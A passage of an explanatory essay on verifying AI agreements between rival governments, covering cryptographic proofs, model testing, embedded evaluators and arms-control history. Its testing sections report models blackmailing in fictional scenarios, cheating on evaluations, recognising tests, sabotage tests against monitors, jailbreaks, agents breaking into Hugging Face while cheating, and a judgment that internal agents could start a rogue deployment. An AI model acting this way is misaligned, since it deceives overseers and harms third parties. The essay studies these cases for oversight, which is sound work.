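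Hosts would also have reason to hesitate because whoever controlled a device that can disconnect or destroy a chip might be able to shut down a rival's data centres in a crisis. Baker, Kulp and colleagues advise caution with any mechanism that, like this one, combines inspection and enforcement. They suggest requiring several parties to approve an enforcement action, but that would not protect the host from a fault in the enclosure.

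### Zero-knowledge proofs of AI computations

A zero-knowledge proof could remove the need to trust anyone's chips. The host would commit to its records, as Perry proposed for warhead inventories, and then prove mathematically that the recorded training used fewer than 10²⁴ operations. The inspector could check the proof on an ordinary computer without seeing the weights, the data or the exact size of the run.

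The main obstacle is the amount of computation that cryptographic proofs require. *Towards Verifiable AI with Lightweight Cryptographic Proofs of Inference* (Anchuri, Campanelli and colleagues, 2026) reports that existing systems need hundreds of seconds to prove one answer from a model with a billion weights. *Infrastructure for Verifiable AI* (2026) lists seven open problems that keep such proofs from being practical. One is that AI chips work with rounded values, while proof systems generally need exact arithmetic.

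Producing these proofs takes less computing than it used to. By 2026 researchers could prove about 174 tokens a minute from GPT-2, a small model from 2019, and about 86 a minute from Google's Gemma 3, and checking a proof took at most a few seconds. They reached 1,855 tokens a minute by spreading the work over many machines. This might be fast enough to check a sample of answers, but a large training run involves far more computing. If proving a run took a thousand times as much computing as the run itself, a month of training would take 83 years to prove on the same chips.

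Sampling could reduce the computation this takes. In Anchuri and colleagues' method, the host commits to all the intermediate numbers in a calculation, then reveals a few of them along randomly chosen paths from the answer back to the question. This takes much less computation than a full proof, but the inspector sees some of the model's internal values, so the host gives up some secrecy. Cankaya would preserve secrecy by using full proofs for a random sample of the records, if these proofs come to need little enough computation to replace the sealed room.

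An inspector can still learn something from a procedure that uses a "zero-knowledge" proof. *FlashProve-Next* (2026), a design for companies that sell access to their models, lists what an observer could see: the question and the answer, how many tokens the model used in its hidden reasoning, how quickly the answer arrived, when the company updated the model, and an upper limit on the model's size. Customers can already see some of this, but a rival that collected it for years might learn how fast the company was improving its models.

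This kind of proof can cover training size, which is a matter of arithmetic, but it doesn't suit claims that depend on something outside the computer, such as a doctor's judgement or a laboratory test of a new drug. *Can AI Oversight Be Zero Knowledge?* (2026) notes earlier results that limit how quickly anyone can verify such claims, even when there is nothing to hide.

As with Perry's warhead records, a proof can cover only what the host has recorded.

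### How soon inspections could start

The Oxford, RAND and MIRI reports, all from 2024 or 2025, conclude that inspections could eventually work. They disagree more about what is available now.

| Report | Ready soonest | Needs more time | Prospects for checking data centres |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harack and colleagues (Oxford) | Checks that rely on staff; confidential computing on some existing chips | Separate devices, perhaps several months; new features inside chips, several years | Not possible today, but possible within a few years of serious effort |
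| Baker and colleagues (RAND) | Whistleblowers, interviews and intelligence work | Chip features, network taps and sensors, which hosts could probably evade until research advances | Possible if researchers solve the listed problems |
| Scher and Thiergart (MIRI) | Physical inspections, immediately | One form of FlexHEG, under two years to design and test; most other methods, years | Probably feasible, given strong political will |

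Researchers disagree about how far to rely on the simple methods. Scher and Thiergart expect whistleblower programmes and interviews to be effective. Baker and colleagues think these methods could provide some assurance with little preparation, but say their effectiveness depends on how many people know about a violation and how loyal those people are. Harack and colleagues would not base an agreement on them alone. The doubts are reasonable in this case, because a training run on a few thousand chips might need only a small team, which a government could choose for its loyalty.

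Scher and Thiergart also argue that access can often make up for missing technology. Inspectors who can walk around a data centre and look at its code can find out what it is doing without a sophisticated sensor. Such inspections may well be the fastest way to start, but they reveal much of what the technology is supposed to keep secret.

None of the reports offers an easy way to find undeclared data centres. *How to Catch a GPU* (2026) criticises earlier proposals for not working out at what point a violation needs too little computing to be detected. This matters because better training methods keep reducing the computing needed for a given ability. Models trained within a limit of 10²⁴ operations might become much more capable over the years, and lowering the limit in response would force inspectors to look for ever smaller sites.

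The lead times also depend on engineering that has only just begun. Amodo is building a pilot system that combines network taps with recomputation on a rack of NVIDIA H200 chips, according to its *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* (2026). The startup Lucid Computing runs a test site with racks of H100 servers, where a government-funded team tries to defeat the inspection methods.

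Amodo builds this kind of hardware and wants governments to support it, so its confidence that inspections are possible is not independent evidence. The tests at Lucid may provide independent evidence, since Amodo says the team attacking the system has technical authority over the test plan and publishes the failures too.

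## Can testing show what an AI model will not do?

An inspector could learn from chips and logs how much computing went into a model, but would have to test the model to find out whether it will help someone build a weapon or break into a bank. A single success proves that the model can do something, but no number of failed attempts quite proves that it cannot. A rival most wants to know what the model cannot do, which is the first level of Drexler's ladder.

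A model may fail a test because it lacks the ability or because its developer trained it to refuse. A refusal should reassure a rival much less than a lack of ability, because the host has the weights and can train the model to stop refusing. To show that a model cannot do something, the host would probably have to let the inspector test a version that doesn't refuse.

### What a clean record proves

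Suppose an inspector sends a model 3,000 requests and it never takes a forbidden action. If the model fails on each request with probability *p*, independently of the others, the chance of seeing no failures is (1 − *p*)³⁰⁰⁰. This falls to 5 per cent when *p* is about 0.001, so the inspector can say with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below about 0.1 per cent. As a rule of thumb, *n* trials without a failure give an upper limit of 3/*n* on the failure rate at this confidence level.

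If people used a popular model 100 million times a day, a limit of 0.1 per cent would still allow 100,000 failures a day. To bring the limit down to one failure a day, the inspector would need about 300 million trials without a failure.

The calculation also assumes that the scoring detects every failure. If it misses half of them, 3,000 clean results only show that the failure rate is below about 0.2 per cent.

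A bigger problem is that the limit applies only to requests like the ones in the test. Suppose a model always fails on one odd kind of request that makes up a millionth of its use. A random sample of 3,000 requests would have a 0.3 per cent chance of including one, yet the model would fail about 100 times a day. Somebody who wanted to misuse the model could look for that kind of request and send it as often as they liked. They could also keep repeating a request that the model usually refuses. If it refuses 99.9 per cent of the time, someone who tries 1,000 times has a 63 per cent chance of getting an answer.

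Inspectors can search for unusual requests instead of sampling at random. This usually finds more failures, but the value of a clean result then depends on how well the inspectors think of requests to try, which nobody can quantify. OpenAI's *Detecting and reducing scheming in AI models* (2025) adds that models may recognise when someone is testing them, which makes the results harder to interpret. Some hidden behaviour may also escape any feasible amount of testing.

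### OpenAI and Anthropic test each other's models

In summer 2025, OpenAI and Anthropic ran their own safety tests on each other's models and published the results on the same day. Both tested released models through the public API, the interface that customers' programs use, so neither had to hand over weights. Each company also relaxed some of the safety filters that run outside its models, because they would have blocked the tests.

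*Findings from a Pilot Anthropic—OpenAI Alignment Evaluation Exercise* (Bowman, Srivastava and colleagues, 2025) reports Anthropic's tests of four OpenAI models. An AI agent based on Claude held thousands of simulated conversations with the models, and Claude also scored the results. None was "egregiously misaligned", but GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 often helped simulated users with plainly harmful projects, such as planning an attack on a sporting event. A simple direct request was usually enough. OpenAI's o3 model behaved as well as or better than Anthropic's own models on most of the tests.

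OpenAI (2025) tested Claude Opus 4 and Claude Sonnet 4. They were good at resisting users' attempts to trick them into revealing a password, but more vulnerable than o3 and o4-mini to jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to bypass a model's safety training. In one of the jailbreak tests, Claude did about as well as o3 once OpenAI accounted for the automatic grader's mistakes.

OpenAI and Anthropic were each better at testing their own models. In one set of tests, OpenAI replayed to Claude conversations that OpenAI's testers had used to trick particular OpenAI models. Claude did well, but OpenAI had expected this and warned that other models might have weaknesses that these conversations did not test.

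The tools in Anthropic's tests were built for Claude and made some OpenAI models look less capable than they were. GPT-4o and o3 made clear errors with them in about 6 per cent of all conversations, often by saying they were using a tool and then stopping before they did. In a test of whether models could carry out sabotage without a monitor noticing, the Claude models succeeded much more often than OpenAI's. Bowman and colleagues attributed most of the difference to the test setup, which did not preserve the models' hidden reasoning from one turn to the next.

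A test of what a model cannot do has a serious weakness, because an inspector who doesn't know how to use a rival's model well will see it fail and may conclude that it is safe. The host knows how to get the best out of the model but has a reason not to help.

The two companies also had unequal access to each other's models' reasoning. Anthropic could not use tests that depended on reading a model's private reasoning, whereas OpenAI's report quotes Claude's. In one passage, Claude recognises an attempt to extract a password and plans not to reveal it, but then reveals it while explaining its refusal. A tester who saw only the answer would have known that the model failed, but not that it had recognised the trick.

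In one set of fictional scenarios, Bowman and colleagues gave models a chance to blackmail somebody, and o3 did so in 9 per cent of samples and o4-mini in 1 per cent. The researchers recommended treating such results as "existence proofs" that a model will sometimes do this, not as measurements of how dangerous it is. Finding no blackmail would have shown even less. Anthropic used 100 samples for each result in the standard version of these scenarios, and a model with a true blackmail rate of 1 per cent would show no blackmail in 100 samples 37 per cent of the time.

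The two companies in the exercise compete for the same customers. In 2025 Anthropic also cut off OpenAI's general access to Claude for breaking its terms of service, according to Cybernews' *Anthropic pulls the plug on OpenAI's access to Claude models*. OpenAI had reportedly connected Claude to its internal tools to compare the two companies' models at writing, coding and safety. OpenAI called such comparisons standard in the industry, and Anthropic said it would keep the access open for benchmarking and safety evaluations. Safety testing is hard to separate from competitive use, because a company that learns how a rival's model handles a harmful request can use the answer to improve its own model, even without distillation.

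### American tests of Chinese models

The United States government can test some Chinese models without asking anyone, because their developers publish weights that anyone can download. DeepSeek is one such developer, and the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the standards agency NIST, has evaluated several of its models. NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek AI Models Finds Shortcomings and Risks* reported that DeepSeek's models lagged behind American models in performance, cost, security and adoption. In April 2026 the centre tested a newer DeepSeek model and put it about eight months behind the leading models, according to NIST's *CAISI Evaluation of DeepSeek V4 Pro*.

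A real rival ran these tests, and its government had an interest in the result. The first report said that DeepSeek was helping to drive a rapid rise in the worldwide use of Chinese models, which Washington would like to slow. Because the weights are public, others can repeat the tests wherever the centre describes them fully enough.

A government can estimate roughly how strong the model is overall from its eight-month lag, but it can't rule out any particular ability, because a model that is well behind on average could still be good at the one thing a rival fears. It is also hard to say what a model with published weights will not do, since anybody can train it further after the test.

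CAISI also tests American models, under voluntary agreements. OpenAI has one with CAISI and a similar one with the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), and says that working with both has improved its safeguards against biological misuse. OpenAI's *Working with US CAISI and UK AISI* (2025) describes how CAISI examined ChatGPT Agent, a product that can operate a computer for its user. CAISI's experts found two security flaws but at first thought attackers could not exploit them. After more work, they found an attack that succeeded about half the time. If they had stopped earlier, they would have reported that the flaws were harmless.

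### When a model cheats on the test

Testers may even disagree about what they have seen a model do. METR, an American nonprofit that evaluates AI models, measures a model's "time horizon", the length of task it can complete half the time, judged by how long the task would take a skilled person. In June 2026 METR's result for OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol was 11.3 hours, 71 hours or over 270 hours, depending on how METR scored attempts in which the model cheated. METR did not consider the figures robust.

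Counting a cheated task as a success gives the model credit for work it didn't do. But counting it as a failure may underestimate the model, which might have managed the task honestly if it had tried. Cheating can also be evidence of an ability that matters more than the task. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* recounts that in July 2026 OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models, while trying to cheat on a cybersecurity test. Recording only a failed test would have left out the break-in, which was the most important result.

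If two governments had agreed to ban models with a time horizon above 100 hours, GPT-5.6 Sol would have passed under two of the scoring rules and failed under the third. The governments could have disagreed about the result without either one lying or hiding data. To prevent this, they would have had to agree in advance on how to score cheating, and they might not have known the question would come up.

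### Testing on the developer's terms

When only the developer has a model, outsiders can test it only as far as the developer allows. METR has had more access than most. For its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI let it test their most capable internal models and read the models' unedited reasoning. According to METR's *Progress Report* (2026), the report concluded that AI agents inside these companies plausibly had the ability and motive to start a small "rogue deployment", a group of agents running without people's knowledge. So METR could not give the assurance a rival would want, although the extra access gave it better evidence for that judgment.

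METR also told readers that, apart from cases it noted, the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions. This is a useful compromise because someone who has seen the removed material can tell readers whether it matters without revealing it.

Outsiders with access can also disagree with the developer in public. METR (2026) reviewed part of Anthropic's February 2026 risk report and found that the report did not adequately support its conclusion about the risks of automating AI research. Anthropic had relied partly on a survey of its own staff's use of models, and METR thought the survey was too small and its questions too coarse to provide much evidence about the risk. METR had seen part of the non-public evidence behind the report through other work with the company.

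In September 2026 Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, went further and promised to let evaluators work inside the company with access similar to an employee's. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, pledged to do the same. Amodei said the evaluators should be able to publish key findings "without editorial control". But as late as 5 October, both companies were seeking strict control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people cited in Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews*. The companies feared that evaluators would carry trade secrets to rivals. Anthropic said this account did not accurately describe all of its discussions, and OpenAI said it was not seeking approval over the full text of reports.

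Ten days later, Anthropic announced that six METR employees had desks, company computers and access to its internal systems, according to Reuters' *Anthropic grants outside evaluator METR employee-level access in AI safety push*. OpenAI tried a version of the idea in the summer with METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, as Reuters' *External evaluators find flaws in OpenAI's AI monitoring system in pilot review* describes. It then signed agreements with four organisations on 16 November. *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, by the blogger thezvi, quotes many of their terms. The terms differ a lot, even within one company.

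| Arrangement | What the outsiders can examine | What they can publish |
|---|---|---|
| METR and Redwood at OpenAI, July to August 2026 | Internal code, documents and some staff, with an escort and on OpenAI's own devices | A broad summary of a 61-page report. OpenAI could redact it, and they could not independently disclose the redactions |
| METR at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | Roughly what Anthropic's own risk assessors see, except model architecture, customer data and legally privileged material | Its findings, with no veto. Anthropic can require narrow redactions, which METR can dispute in public |
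| SecureBio at Anthropic, announced October 2026 | The chapter on chemical and biological weapons in a risk report | Only what Anthropic approves |
| Apollo Research at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models, training data and monitoring records, over four months | Two reports. OpenAI can ask for redactions of confidential information, but not just because a finding is unfavourable |
| Transluce at OpenAI, agreed November 2026 | Selected models and OpenAI's own alignment tests, over six weeks | Nothing about models that OpenAI uses only internally |

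Anthropic's arrangement with METR comes close to what Amodei promised, although it covers only one evaluator so far. OpenAI's agreements fall short of Altman's pledge. The assessors cannot read the company's internal messages, and none of the projects involves checking whether OpenAI follows its own safety commitments. Three safety researchers whom OpenAI had recently dismissed said the structure would make it easy for the company to hide things. They are in a dispute with OpenAI, but the published terms support at least part of their complaint. For instance, Apollo can't publish what an employee tells it unless OpenAI formally confirms it or Apollo establishes it independently, though Apollo can say when OpenAI has declined to confirm something.

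OpenAI also chooses which staff Apollo may speak to, according to Mother Jones' *OpenAI's "independent assessment" doesn't look independent at all* (2026). The magazine's parent organisation has sued OpenAI, so it is not neutral either. ITPro's *OpenAI pens AI safety agreement with four firms* reports that results are still to come, and that OpenAI presented the agreements as a first phase that also supports its commitments under a voluntary White House accord.

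Both companies choose their own evaluators. Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator and will pay for the work, even though Accenture and Anthropic already run a joint business group. Some evaluators have argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators shouldn't have other significant business with the companies they assess. METR takes no payment for its evaluations, but companies give it free use of their models. A foreign government would presumably want a say in choosing the evaluator, whoever paid.

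### Do auditors need more than questions and answers?

METR thinks outside researchers should ideally have access to code and infrastructure "comparable to what an employee studying similar questions would typically have", as Mother Jones quotes it. That includes the code for training a model. A developer could reply that this code is the know-how it most needs to protect, and that the model's behavior is what matters to the public.

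The trouble with judging a model only by its answers is that the auditor is back to counting clean trials. Apollo's project at OpenAI shows what other evidence could add. Apollo is to assess four claims:

1. Training did not give the models an incentive to work covertly against their developer.
2. Strong tests do not provoke them to do so.
3. They have not tried it while OpenAI was using them internally.
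4. If a model reasoned about doing so, OpenAI could detect it.

An auditor could check the second claim with questions and answers alone. Checking the first requires training records, and checking the third requires logs of what the models did. The logs are especially valuable because they record real use, whereas test requests may not resemble the ones a model will receive later. But an auditor can learn little from logs about situations that haven't arisen, and they help only if somebody can spot a violation in them.

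Auditors may have more material than they can read. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and Redwood researchers had six days on site in total and had to delegate much of the analysis to AI agents, whose judgement they considered significantly worse than a human researcher's. Ryan Greenblatt, one of the researchers, said the agents' output was often wrong, overconfident or missing important details. More access would not have helped much without more time.

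According to Clubic's *Six évaluateurs indépendants s'installent chez Anthropic*, Anthropic still withholds its models' architecture from METR because evaluators may also work for other companies. Anthropic says it will generally try to share architectural details, after an internal review, when an assessment needs them. METR's team also works separately from colleagues who collaborate with Anthropic on other projects. The industry is also discussing having the developer's staff watch evaluators at work, and barring an evaluator from working inside two companies at once. These precautions make sense if people carry know-how with them, as Collins's laser builders did.

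Some information is both a trade secret and evidence of risk, so protecting secrets can conflict with disclosing risks. A person familiar with past evaluations told Reuters that this overlap leads to arguments and redactions. For instance, a new training method might make a model more capable but also teach it to cheat. If an auditor could report only that "training encourages cheating," the method would stay secret, but a rival government would have to take the auditor's word for it.

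Researchers could repeat the 1967 warhead test with AI models by planting faults in them and letting auditors search with different levels of access. They would learn how many more faults auditors find with greater access, and how much secret information that access reveals. These results would be a better basis for an agreement than the current bargaining between developers and the evaluators they have picked.

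### The inspector's secrets

Inspectors also have secrets to protect, especially their test questions. A host who knows the questions in advance can train a model to pass the test without changing how it otherwise behaves. If the inspector tests the model through the host's API, the host receives every question, so the inspector may be able to use each one only once. American testers can keep their questions private when testing a model such as DeepSeek V4 Pro, because they can run it on their own computers.

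Some questions are also dangerous to publish. Bowman and colleagues printed examples only after removing the names of weapons and the steps for making them. A government testing for knowledge of nuclear weapons would also worry that its questions might show a rival what it knows and what it fears.

But secret tests are hard for the host to trust. A hostile inspector could write questions that any model would fail, or change the pass mark after seeing the results. Anthropic has released several of its tests, and Bowman and colleagues think releasing tests openly could do more than repeated joint exercises, which take a lot of work to arrange. Other researchers can find mistakes in published tests, but developers can also train on them, either deliberately or because the questions end up in data collected from the internet.

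The inspector could reduce the host's worry by giving it a hash of the questions and scoring rules before the test. A trusted third party could then read a random sample of the questions to check that they were fair. A sealed computer room like Cankaya's could keep the questions from the host and the weights from the inspector during the test, and attestation could show that the tested model is the one in use.

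If the model fails the test and the host disputes the result, the inspector may have to show the host the questions the model failed. The host could then fix the model's answers to those questions without fixing the underlying problem, so the inspector would need new questions for the next test.

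## When do rival governments accept this kind of inspection?

A company that admits outside evaluators mainly risks its trade secrets, but a government that admits a rival's inspectors may also be helping the rival to attack it. Even if the inspectors learn nothing about how to build a weapon, they could find out where the weapons are, who guards them, or how few of them work.

In *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (2019), the political scientists Coe and Vaynman argue that this danger is the main obstacle to limits on weapons. Two rivals could negotiate the outcome that an arms race would produce and save the cost of the race, yet they seldom do. The usual explanation is that each fears the other will cheat in secret. Since a host could dispel that fear by letting inspectors go anywhere, Coe and Vaynman ask why hosts refuse.

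### The transparency–security trade-off

In Coe and Vaynman's model, a host promises not to arm and a rival rewards it for keeping the promise. Let *τ* be the chance that the rival detects an attempt to arm that has not yet succeeded. More access for inspectors raises *τ*. A deal has to meet two conditions at the same level of access:

- **Transparency:** *τ* must be high enough that the host expects to lose by cheating.
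- **Security:** *τ* must be low enough that the rival would rather keep the deal than use what its inspectors have learned to attack the host or outbuild it.

Some invented numbers show how these can conflict. The example leaves out discounting of the future and assumes the same punishment for cheating at every level of access. Suppose peace is worth 100 units to the two sides together. Without a deal, the rival gets 50, the host gets 40, and they waste 10 on an arms race. An attempt to arm uses up 1 unit of the host's resources and has a 10 per cent chance of success, which would give the host 90 units instead of 40. An attempt therefore gains the host an average of 0.1 × 50 − 1 = 4 units.

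The rival can offer the host at most 10 units for complying, because that is all the deal saves. A host that cheats loses this reward if the new weapon appears, which has a probability of 0.1, or if the attempt fails and the rival detects it, which has a probability of 0.9*τ*. The host doesn't gain by cheating if its expected loss, 10(0.1 + 0.9*τ*), is at least 4, which requires *τ* to be at least one third.

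The host can also expel the inspectors and arm openly, which is worth 40 + 4 = 44. The deal must leave it at least that much, so the rival can get no more than 56. In a conflict without inspections, the rival would get 50. If inspections add 12*τ* to this, the rival will keep the deal as long as *τ* is no more than one half, and any level between a third and a half will work. But if the inspected site is full of other secrets and inspections add 24*τ*, the limit falls to a quarter. The rival still needs at least a third, so no level of access supports a deal.

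In the model, a deal is always possible if inspections give the rival no military advantage, however tempting it is to cheat. Information barriers and sealed computer rooms are attempts to get closer to that situation.

Rivals can also avoid the problem if they can see enough from outside. Between the world wars, the great powers limited their large warships without inspections, because such ships took years to build, usually in the open, where spies and newspapers could follow the work. The same governments failed to limit armies and aircraft. Inspections could have checked such limits, as the Allies had shown by supervising Germany's disarmament, but Britain did not want inspectors at home. In 1932 the Admiralty warned that inspectors might discover that some stocks of war material had fallen "to a dangerously low level". British ministers also feared that France, which relied on a British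 guarantee against German attack, would see how little the guarantee was worth.

Britain was hiding what its forces could not do. Drexler put that kind of knowledge at the bottom of his ladder and thought sharing it would reassure a rival. That works when the builders of a shield want to prove it is harmless, but a country that depends on looking strong has good reason to hide its weaknesses.

The theory is hard to test, because nobody can measure *τ* or the military value of a secret in advance. Coe and Vaynman rely largely on what officials said at the time, and an official who opposes a deal for other reasons can cite the risk of spying. Leaders can also change their minds about that risk without any change in the facts. Before the INF Treaty, for example, Soviet leaders came to believe that their generals' objections to inspection had more to do with bureaucratic excess and incompetence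 than with protecting Soviet power.

### Telling military uses from civilian ones

Vaynman and Tristan Volpe have studied which technologies make the trade-off severe, separating two properties that people often lump together as "dual use". Distinguishability is how easily an observer can tell a military use from a civilian one, which determines how closely inspectors have to look. How much they will see beyond what they came to inspect depends on integration, meaning how widely the technology is used across the armed forces and the economy. *Proving the Negative* (Daley 2026), an essay on arms control and AI, draws on Vaynman and Volpe's comparison of missiles in fixed silos with biotechnology.

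Vaynman and Volpe classified 24 military technologies in this way and looked at what happened when states tried to limit them.

| | Few other uses nearby | Mixed with much else |
|---|---|---|
| **Easy to tell apart** | Long-range missiles from about 1970: agreements with few information problems | Warships, aircraft and armoured vehicles: agreements that relied on intelligence or restricted inspections |
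| **Hard to tell apart** | Production of nuclear material: intrusive inspections that states accepted | Cyber weapons, recent drones, biotechnology since 1953, space systems since 1970: almost no agreements |

Nuclear plants show why the two properties need to be considered separately. The same plant can make reactor fuel or bomb material, so inspectors need to go inside, but they will learn little about the country's tanks or aircraft. In 1967 West German officials worried that Soviet inspectors would steal industrial secrets from West Germany's nuclear plants. They mentioned no danger to the rest of the country's defences, and they saw some benefit in letting Moscow confirm that they weren't building a bomb.

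A ban on anti-satellite weapons was hard to verify because peaceful spacecraft could also serve as weapons, and inspections risked exposing sensitive information. A spacecraft that can dock with a satellite to repair it can also sabotage it. Three rounds of talks, which began in 1978, failed. Soviet negotiators repeatedly asked to put the American Space Shuttle on the list of banned weapons. The Americans replied that it was not a weapon but struggled to find a way to prove it. In 1984 the Reagan administration told Congress that it could not verify a complete ban, and that inspections could reveal too much about American military and civilian satellites.

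Some technologies moved from one part of the table to another, and comparing the same technology before and after is fairer than comparing two different ones, such as missiles and microbes. In 1964 the United States proposed a freeze on long-range missiles and wanted to inspect both missile sites and civilian space-launch sites, because Soviet missiles and space rockets used the same boosters and launch facilities. The Soviet Union refused. By the early 1970s it was putting its missiles in underground silos and launching its larger space rockets from well-known sites above ground. The two countries then agreed to limit missiles without inspections.

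Vaynman and Volpe emphasise this change in the rockets, while Coe and Vaynman emphasise better satellites. Both changes made it easier to count missiles from outside, so we can't tell from the history how much each contributed.

The Biological Weapons Convention, by contrast, still has no standing inspection system. Negotiators spent years on a protocol to create one, but the United States rejected the draft in 2001. Daley points out that a fermenter can make beer, vaccines or a biological weapon, and that the building around it may contain valuable commercial processes unrelated to weapons. Daley lists disputes over commercial confidentiality, defensive research and export controls among the reasons the talks failed. The concern about commercial secrets fits the trade-off well. The concern about defensive research may fit too, since inspecting a vaccine laboratory could presumably reveal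 which diseases its country can't yet stop. A better way of inspecting factories would not have settled the dispute over export controls, which was about who may buy equipment.

### The test-ban talks

In the early 1960s the United States, Britain and the Soviet Union tried to ban all nuclear tests. Seismic stations could detect underground explosions from a distance but could not always tell them from earthquakes. The American and British governments therefore wanted to send inspectors to the sites of some tremors.

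The Soviet position changed several times. Time's *World Test Ban Chronology* records that Moscow proposed three inspections in August 1960, when the United States wanted 20. In November 1961 Moscow withdrew the offer, saying that the West only wanted to send in "NATO spies". A U.S. Department of State *Editorial Note* on the summer of 1962 quotes the American ambassador, Llewellyn Thompson, as calling the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, "obsessed with idea we want to locate his missiles". Thompson expected Khrushchev to accept at most one or two inspections a year, and probably none, though he did not think this fear was the only reason.

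By early 1963 the Soviet Union was again offering two or three inspections and the United States was asking for seven. The difference mattered more if the West expected many secret tests, because either number of inspections would probably have missed a single one. Suppose seismic stations recorded 50 suspicious events in a year and inspectors picked which ones to visit at random. If one event was a secret test, three inspections would have a 6 per cent chance of finding it, and seven would have a 14 per cent chance. If ten were secret tests, the chance of finding at least one would be about 50 per cent with three inspections and 81 per cent with seven.

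The number of inspections was also a poor measure of how much they would reveal. A long visit over a wide area might expose more than several short ones, and the two sides had not agreed on what inspectors could do. At ten meetings in January 1963, they discussed procedures and exchanged information about seismic stations, including a list of 73 in the Soviet Union, according to a U.S. Department of State *Editorial Note*. The Soviet side then ended the meetings.

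In April, President John F. Kennedy and British Prime Minister Harold Macmillan wrote to Khrushchev that the gap between three and seven "should not be impossible to resolve". Their letter, reproduced in the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram From the Department of State to the Embassy* (1963), mentions neutral countries' suggestion to agree on a total for several years instead of a yearly quota, which would have let inspectors save visits for suspicious periods. The letter also describes a deadlock. Khrushchev wanted to settle the number of inspections first and expected the rest to follow easily, while the Western governments would not agree on a number until they knew what an inspection would involve.

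On 15 July Khrushchev told the American and British envoys that he would accept no inspections. He would still allow "black boxes", or automatic seismic stations, according to the U.S. Department of State's *Telegram 154 from Moscow, July 16*. The three countries gave up on banning underground tests. On 5 August they signed a treaty banning tests in the atmosphere, in space and under water, a ban that needed no inspectors.

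Coe and Vaynman would predict this outcome, since the three governments limited only what they could check from outside. The bargaining fits their theory less well, because if three inspections would not have exposed the Soviet missile force, it is hard to see why seven would have, or why three became intolerable a few months later. The American envoy, Averell Harriman, thought Khrushchev wanted a treaty mainly to isolate China, according to a further U.S. Department of State *Editorial Note*. If he was right, the governments agreed to a treaty in 1963 for political reasons and left out underground tests because those were hard to inspect.

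Politics affected the Western demand too. Daley, drawing on the political scientist Nancy Gallagher's history of nuclear verification, gives the example of cavity decoupling, in which a state hides a nuclear test by exploding the bomb in a large underground cavity to weaken the seismic signal. The method was real, but nobody knew how practical it was. Opponents of a ban could assume it would be easy and call any treaty unverifiable, while supporters could point to the difficulty of digging the cavity and keeping it secret. Science could narrow this disagreement, but someone still had to decide how much risk of cheating to accept.

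### Weapons inspectors in Iraq

After the 1991 Gulf War, the United Nations sent inspectors to make sure that Iraq gave up its nuclear, biological and chemical weapons. Iraq had hidden much of its nuclear programme before the war, and it hid most of its biological weapons programme afterwards, until a son-in-law of President Saddam Hussein defected over a family quarrel.

The United States was also trying to overthrow Saddam. Coe and Vaynman, drawing on research by Gregory Koblentz, describe how the CIA penetrated the inspection teams and reportedly used their visits to coordinate with people plotting a coup. The inspectors had good reasons to visit the places most important to Saddam's safety. His palaces were big enough to hide weapons work, but he also lived in them. The Special Security Office was responsible for both hiding the weapons programmes and keeping Saddam alive. Almost all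 the visits that Iraq obstructed involved such sites, and in captured recordings Saddam and his officials discuss whether giving in to the inspectors' latest request would endanger the regime.

By 1996 Iraq had suspended its weapons programmes and had none of those weapons left, though it planned to restart the programmes once sanctions ended. Senior American officials took its obstruction of inspectors as evidence that it was still hiding weapons. Some intelligence analysts suggested that Saddam might also be worried about his own safety. Iraq would have kept inspectors out of the same buildings for either reason, so its refusals could not show which explanation was right.

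Coe and Vaynman go too far in concluding that Iraq resisted thorough inspections only because of this danger, and that without it there would have been no war in 2003. An Iraq that intended to rebuild its weapons would have had a reason to resist permanent inspections even if no inspector had ever worked for the CIA. Washington also wanted Saddam gone, so it might not have rewarded him for complying.

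The case is stronger evidence about neutral inspectors. In principle, an international body can solve the problem by looking at everything and reporting only whether the host has complied. This works only if the host believes the body will keep its secrets, and the host has good reason to doubt this when a rival places spies on the inspection teams.

### Iran and the end of New START

The 2015 nuclear agreement with Iran provided for close monitoring of reactors and centrifuge plants, but not of the military bases where Iran had reportedly tested the kind of explosives needed for a nuclear weapon. Critics saw this as a flaw. Coe and Vaynman reply that visits to those bases could have given the United States targets for a future attack, and that Iran might have refused any deal that included such visits.

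How much it matters that inspectors can't enter military bases depends on which step an agreement limits. Making bomb material takes large plants and a lot of time. Turning it into a weapon is a smaller, faster job that engineers can do at many sites and disguise as ordinary explosives work. Inspectors therefore have less need to search military bases if the agreement stops a state from making the material. But if the state already has undeclared bomb material, inspectors who visit only the reactors will miss the work of turning it into a weapon.

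New START shows that a government can stop accepting inspections it once allowed. Russia invaded Ukraine in February 2022 and suspended its part in the treaty's transparency measures a year later, according to the American Academy of Arts and Sciences' *The Future of Nuclear Arms Control and the Impact of the Russia-Ukraine War*. The treaty expired in February 2026. Between the invasion and the suspension, Russia's relationship with the countries arming Ukraine had changed, while neither side's missiles had become much harder to count. Information about military bases is more useful to a rival when war seems more likely, which could explain the suspension. However, suspending inspections is also an easy way to put pressure on Washington, and the timing fits that explanation just as well.

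If hosts withdraw access when relations worsen, inspections will tend to stop when governments most need them. A treaty can reduce this problem by relying partly on equipment that works without the host's help, such as satellites.

According to New Books Network, Vaynman's book *Enemies in Agreement* (2026) argues that uncertainty caused by a change of leader or social unrest can make arms control possible.

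### Can better monitoring make a deal harder to reach?

Daley, chief AI officer at Canada's Western University, claims that a better monitoring system can leave rivals less room for agreement. In the loop he describes, a host that fears spying restricts access. This leaves doubt about whether it is complying, and opponents of the deal in the other country use that doubt to demand stricter checks. Stricter checks require more access, which makes the host more afraid of spying.

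AI could help a rival learn more than the host meant to reveal, and learn it faster, because software that can find a forbidden training run in a set of records can also work out other things from them. A series of reports that each contain only the words "within the limit" could show how often a laboratory runs experiments. Records of broken chips could show how reliable a country's computing is. The host also has to consider what a rival might learn from the same records years later with better software.

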